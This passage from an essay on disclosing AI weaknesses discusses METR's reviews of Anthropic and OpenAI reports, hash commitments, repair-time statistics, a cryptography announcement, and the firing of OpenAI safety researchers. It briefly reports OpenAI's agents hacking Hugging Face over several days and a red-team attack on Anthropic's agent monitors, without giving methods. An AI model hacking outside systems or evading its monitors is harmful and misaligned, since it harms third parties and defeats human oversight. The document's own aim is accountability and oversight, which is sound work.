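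METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic had made five cuts, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted all five, but said the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These criticisms are minor, but making them required access to the uncut report.

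Reviewing a report's redactions does not reveal what the company left out of both the public and unredacted versions. Anthropic privately told METR two things that were not in its report. An automated scan of its training tasks had failed on 4% of them, and one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems that had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR published both points, but it did not assess whether each of the other things it learned privately should have been in the report.

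Those documents were mainly about the models' behaviour, but METR has also handled something closer to a weakness record. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR gave Anthropic the full 26-page report, gave some of its own staff a redacted version, and told the public that Anthropic had patched some of the weaknesses (METR, 2026). It also told the public that none of the weaknesses it found severely undermined the main claims in the report on Opus 4.6. This arrangement is much like the Forum's three tiers, and it shows that an outside group can publish a useful conclusion about unpatched weaknesses without describing them.

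For other projects, METR prints a short statement about redactions near the top of the report. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where the text notes it, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The statement is easy to understand and doesn't require the companies to reveal anything more. But readers must trust METR's judgement of what is important, and a reader with a different question might have wanted a withheld passage that METR thought irrelevant.

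Readers also have to trust that the reviewers saw enough. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They studied an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Six days may be enough to check a company's main claims, but not to search all its files for something it has not mentioned.

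Companies sometimes review the reviewer's text as well. Lucas Sato of METR listed several things missing from a METR report on an OpenAI model, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Publishing such a list is good practice, because readers can at least judge whether the missing items sound important.

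A reviewer who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. METR's record offers some reassurance. When it reviewed what Anthropic had written about AI automating research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". But METR both tested Anthropic's monitoring and reviewed a report that relied on it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts advised against letting one organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it. The overlap here is mild, because attacking a system to find its faults is closer to auditing than to ordinary consulting, but a second reviewer would remove the doubt about METR's independence.

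Records could also leak from reviewers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for a way in. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. A company could lower the risk by having reviewers read the records on its own premises, as OpenAI did, but the company would then control what they could look at.

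### Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can also prove that it had a record on a certain date without showing the record to anyone at the time. It computes a short code from the file, called a cryptographic hash or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash.

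Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak on 1 March, records it in a file and publishes the file's hash that day. In December a customer claims that the developer didn't know about the problem until the autumn. The developer shows the file to a judge or an agreed reviewer, who recalculates the hash. If the two hashes match, the file existed by 1 March.

The developer has to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an attacker could guess the contents of a short file and check the guess. For example, if a file contained only a severity level from 0 to 4, the attacker could calculate all five hashes and see which one matched.

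The developer can also hash each part of a record with its own random string, then publish a single hash of the list of those hashes. Later it can reveal the date and severity, along with the hashes of the prompt and the harmful answer. Anyone can then confirm that the date and severity belonged to the original record, while the prompt stays secret.

A hash does not prove that the record is true or complete. A company could publish hashes of two contradictory assessments and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Publishing one hash of the entire register of weaknesses every day would prevent this, because each date would have only one version. It would also hide the day of a discovery, since the company would publish a hash whether or not anyone had found anything.

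A daily hash could even expose some omissions. A researcher who had reported a jailbreak on Monday could ask the developer to prove that Tuesday's register included it. This would not help with weaknesses that only the developer's staff knew about. Web browsers use a similar method to check that the certificates identifying websites appear in public logs. AI developers do not appear to publish hashes of their weakness records yet, though doing so would take very little effort.

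A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret has a certain property without revealing the secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates what a quantum computer would need to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and similar currencies. Researchers usually publish the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would run. This team withheld them and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a circuit of a stated size that performed a key step of the attack correctly on most inputs. Sceptics could check the proof without learning how to carry out the attack.

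This would be much harder for a jailbreak. The proof would have to cover the enormous calculation a large model does to produce an answer, and show that the model was the one customers use. It would also need a precise definition of a harmful answer, whereas arithmetic determines the correct result of the circuit's calculation. For now, having a trusted tester run the prompt is simpler and probably more convincing.

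### Counts and repair times

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish figures on how long repairs take. These figures would let customers compare companies without revealing any prompts. But a company can make itself look better by choosing which accurate figures to publish.

The hypothetical developer described earlier receives 12 severe jailbreaks a month, fixes nine of them in two months and leaves the other three working for a year. If it starts counting in January and reports at the end of June, it can truthfully announce an average repair time of two months, because the ones that take a year are still open and so aren't included in the average.

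| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average for weaknesses fixed in the first six months | 2 months |
| Median for all weaknesses, once every one has closed | 2 months |
| Average for all weaknesses, once every one has closed | (9 × 2 + 3 × 12) ÷ 12 = 4.5 months |
| Weaknesses open for more than 90 days, in the long run | 3 × 9 = 27 |

The last figure is the most informative, because hard-to-fix weaknesses make up most of what a thief could use. Developers should therefore publish the number and ages of open records as well as the average repair time. Attackers would learn from the number that a company has many weaknesses, but it would not help them find any.

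Even honest totals depend on definitions, since a company might count a jailbreak as fixed when the exact prompt fails but a slightly different one still works. A company might also report fewer weaknesses because it searched less, so readers would need to know how many hours testers spent looking. An outside reviewer would have to rerun a sample of the supposedly fixed prompts. Comparisons between companies would be unreliable until they agreed on a severity scale.

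### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in mathematics that other people rely on, not in the companies' own models. But a model's ability to find them is a dangerous capability, and the companies faced the usual problem of warning the public without helping attackers.

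In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI told readers what to do but withheld what an attacker would need. They did not disclose which algorithms are affected, how they found the weaknesses or the exact dates of discovery. They said that the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat. Both companies support a faster move to those standards and plan to complete their own move by mid-2027. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

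The companies had published other results much more openly. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discussed two attacks that Anthropic released in July, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened form of the AES cipher. On 30 November Anthropic also described a theoretical attack on standards built to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers concluded that the attack was not practical. Nobody outside a small group can assess the withheld weaknesses in this way.

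The mixture of open and secret findings caused confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that on 2 December the National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster because of what AI companies had privately told it. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement three days later was partly meant to calm people. If the companies and the government had first agreed on one short text about who was affected and how urgently they should act, they could have avoided some of the alarm without revealing any more mathematics.

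Britain's cybersecurity agency was briefed by the US and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026). This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, because the agency has its own specialists. But the public still can't check whether the companies reported them "promptly", as their statement claims. The statement includes no hash that could later be used to verify the dates, although the government presumably knows when it was first told.

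Withholding the methods is reasonable for now, since nobody can replace the world's cryptography in a few weeks. But the methods may not stay secret. Two companies made such discoveries separately, and they acknowledge that laboratories in other countries are advancing too. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones, that would suggest that such weaknesses are often rediscovered and strengthen the case for replacing the affected systems quickly.

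### The OpenAI dismissals and protection for whistleblowers

Outside reviewers rely on answers from employees, who may have to decide how much a secrecy policy lets them say. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved this problem.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety objections or speaking out. The company gave no more specific reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

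The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

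Both accounts could be partly true. An employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the permission doesn't cover, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without seeing the messages and the policy. OpenAI has not said whether the information included records of model weaknesses.

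California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An outside evaluator such as METR is not a listed recipient, so SB 53 would not protect an employee merely for sending METR the same information, though other employment laws might.

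Tight control of weakness records also makes anonymity harder to provide. If only six people have opened a record, a complaint about it could only have come from one of them, and the access log may narrow the search further. If each reader's copy differs slightly, a leaked copy would identify a whistleblower as easily as a thief. A developer could therefore forbid managers to use the logs to trace a complaint, and let only the independent staff who check the logs see them, though a manager could still guess who complained.

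An employee rarely needs to reveal a prompt to report a problem. The record's number, its severity, the date of the report and management's decision would be enough for an official to ask the company for the file. A secrecy policy could state that employees may always give these four facts to the authorities. This rule would protect the prompt and leave less room for argument about whether the employee had disclosed too much. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop also wanted a neutral body, outside government and industry, that people could report to. They cited the system that NASA runs for reports on aviation safety.

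The company could list in advance which employees may speak to evaluators, what they may discuss, and which details they must leave out. METR or another reviewer would receive the same list and could refuse anything outside it. If a dispute arose, a reviewer accepted by both sides could compare the employee's messages with the list and publish only a conclusion, as METR has done for redactions. OpenAI and the three researchers could still agree to this, since neither side would have to make the messages public.
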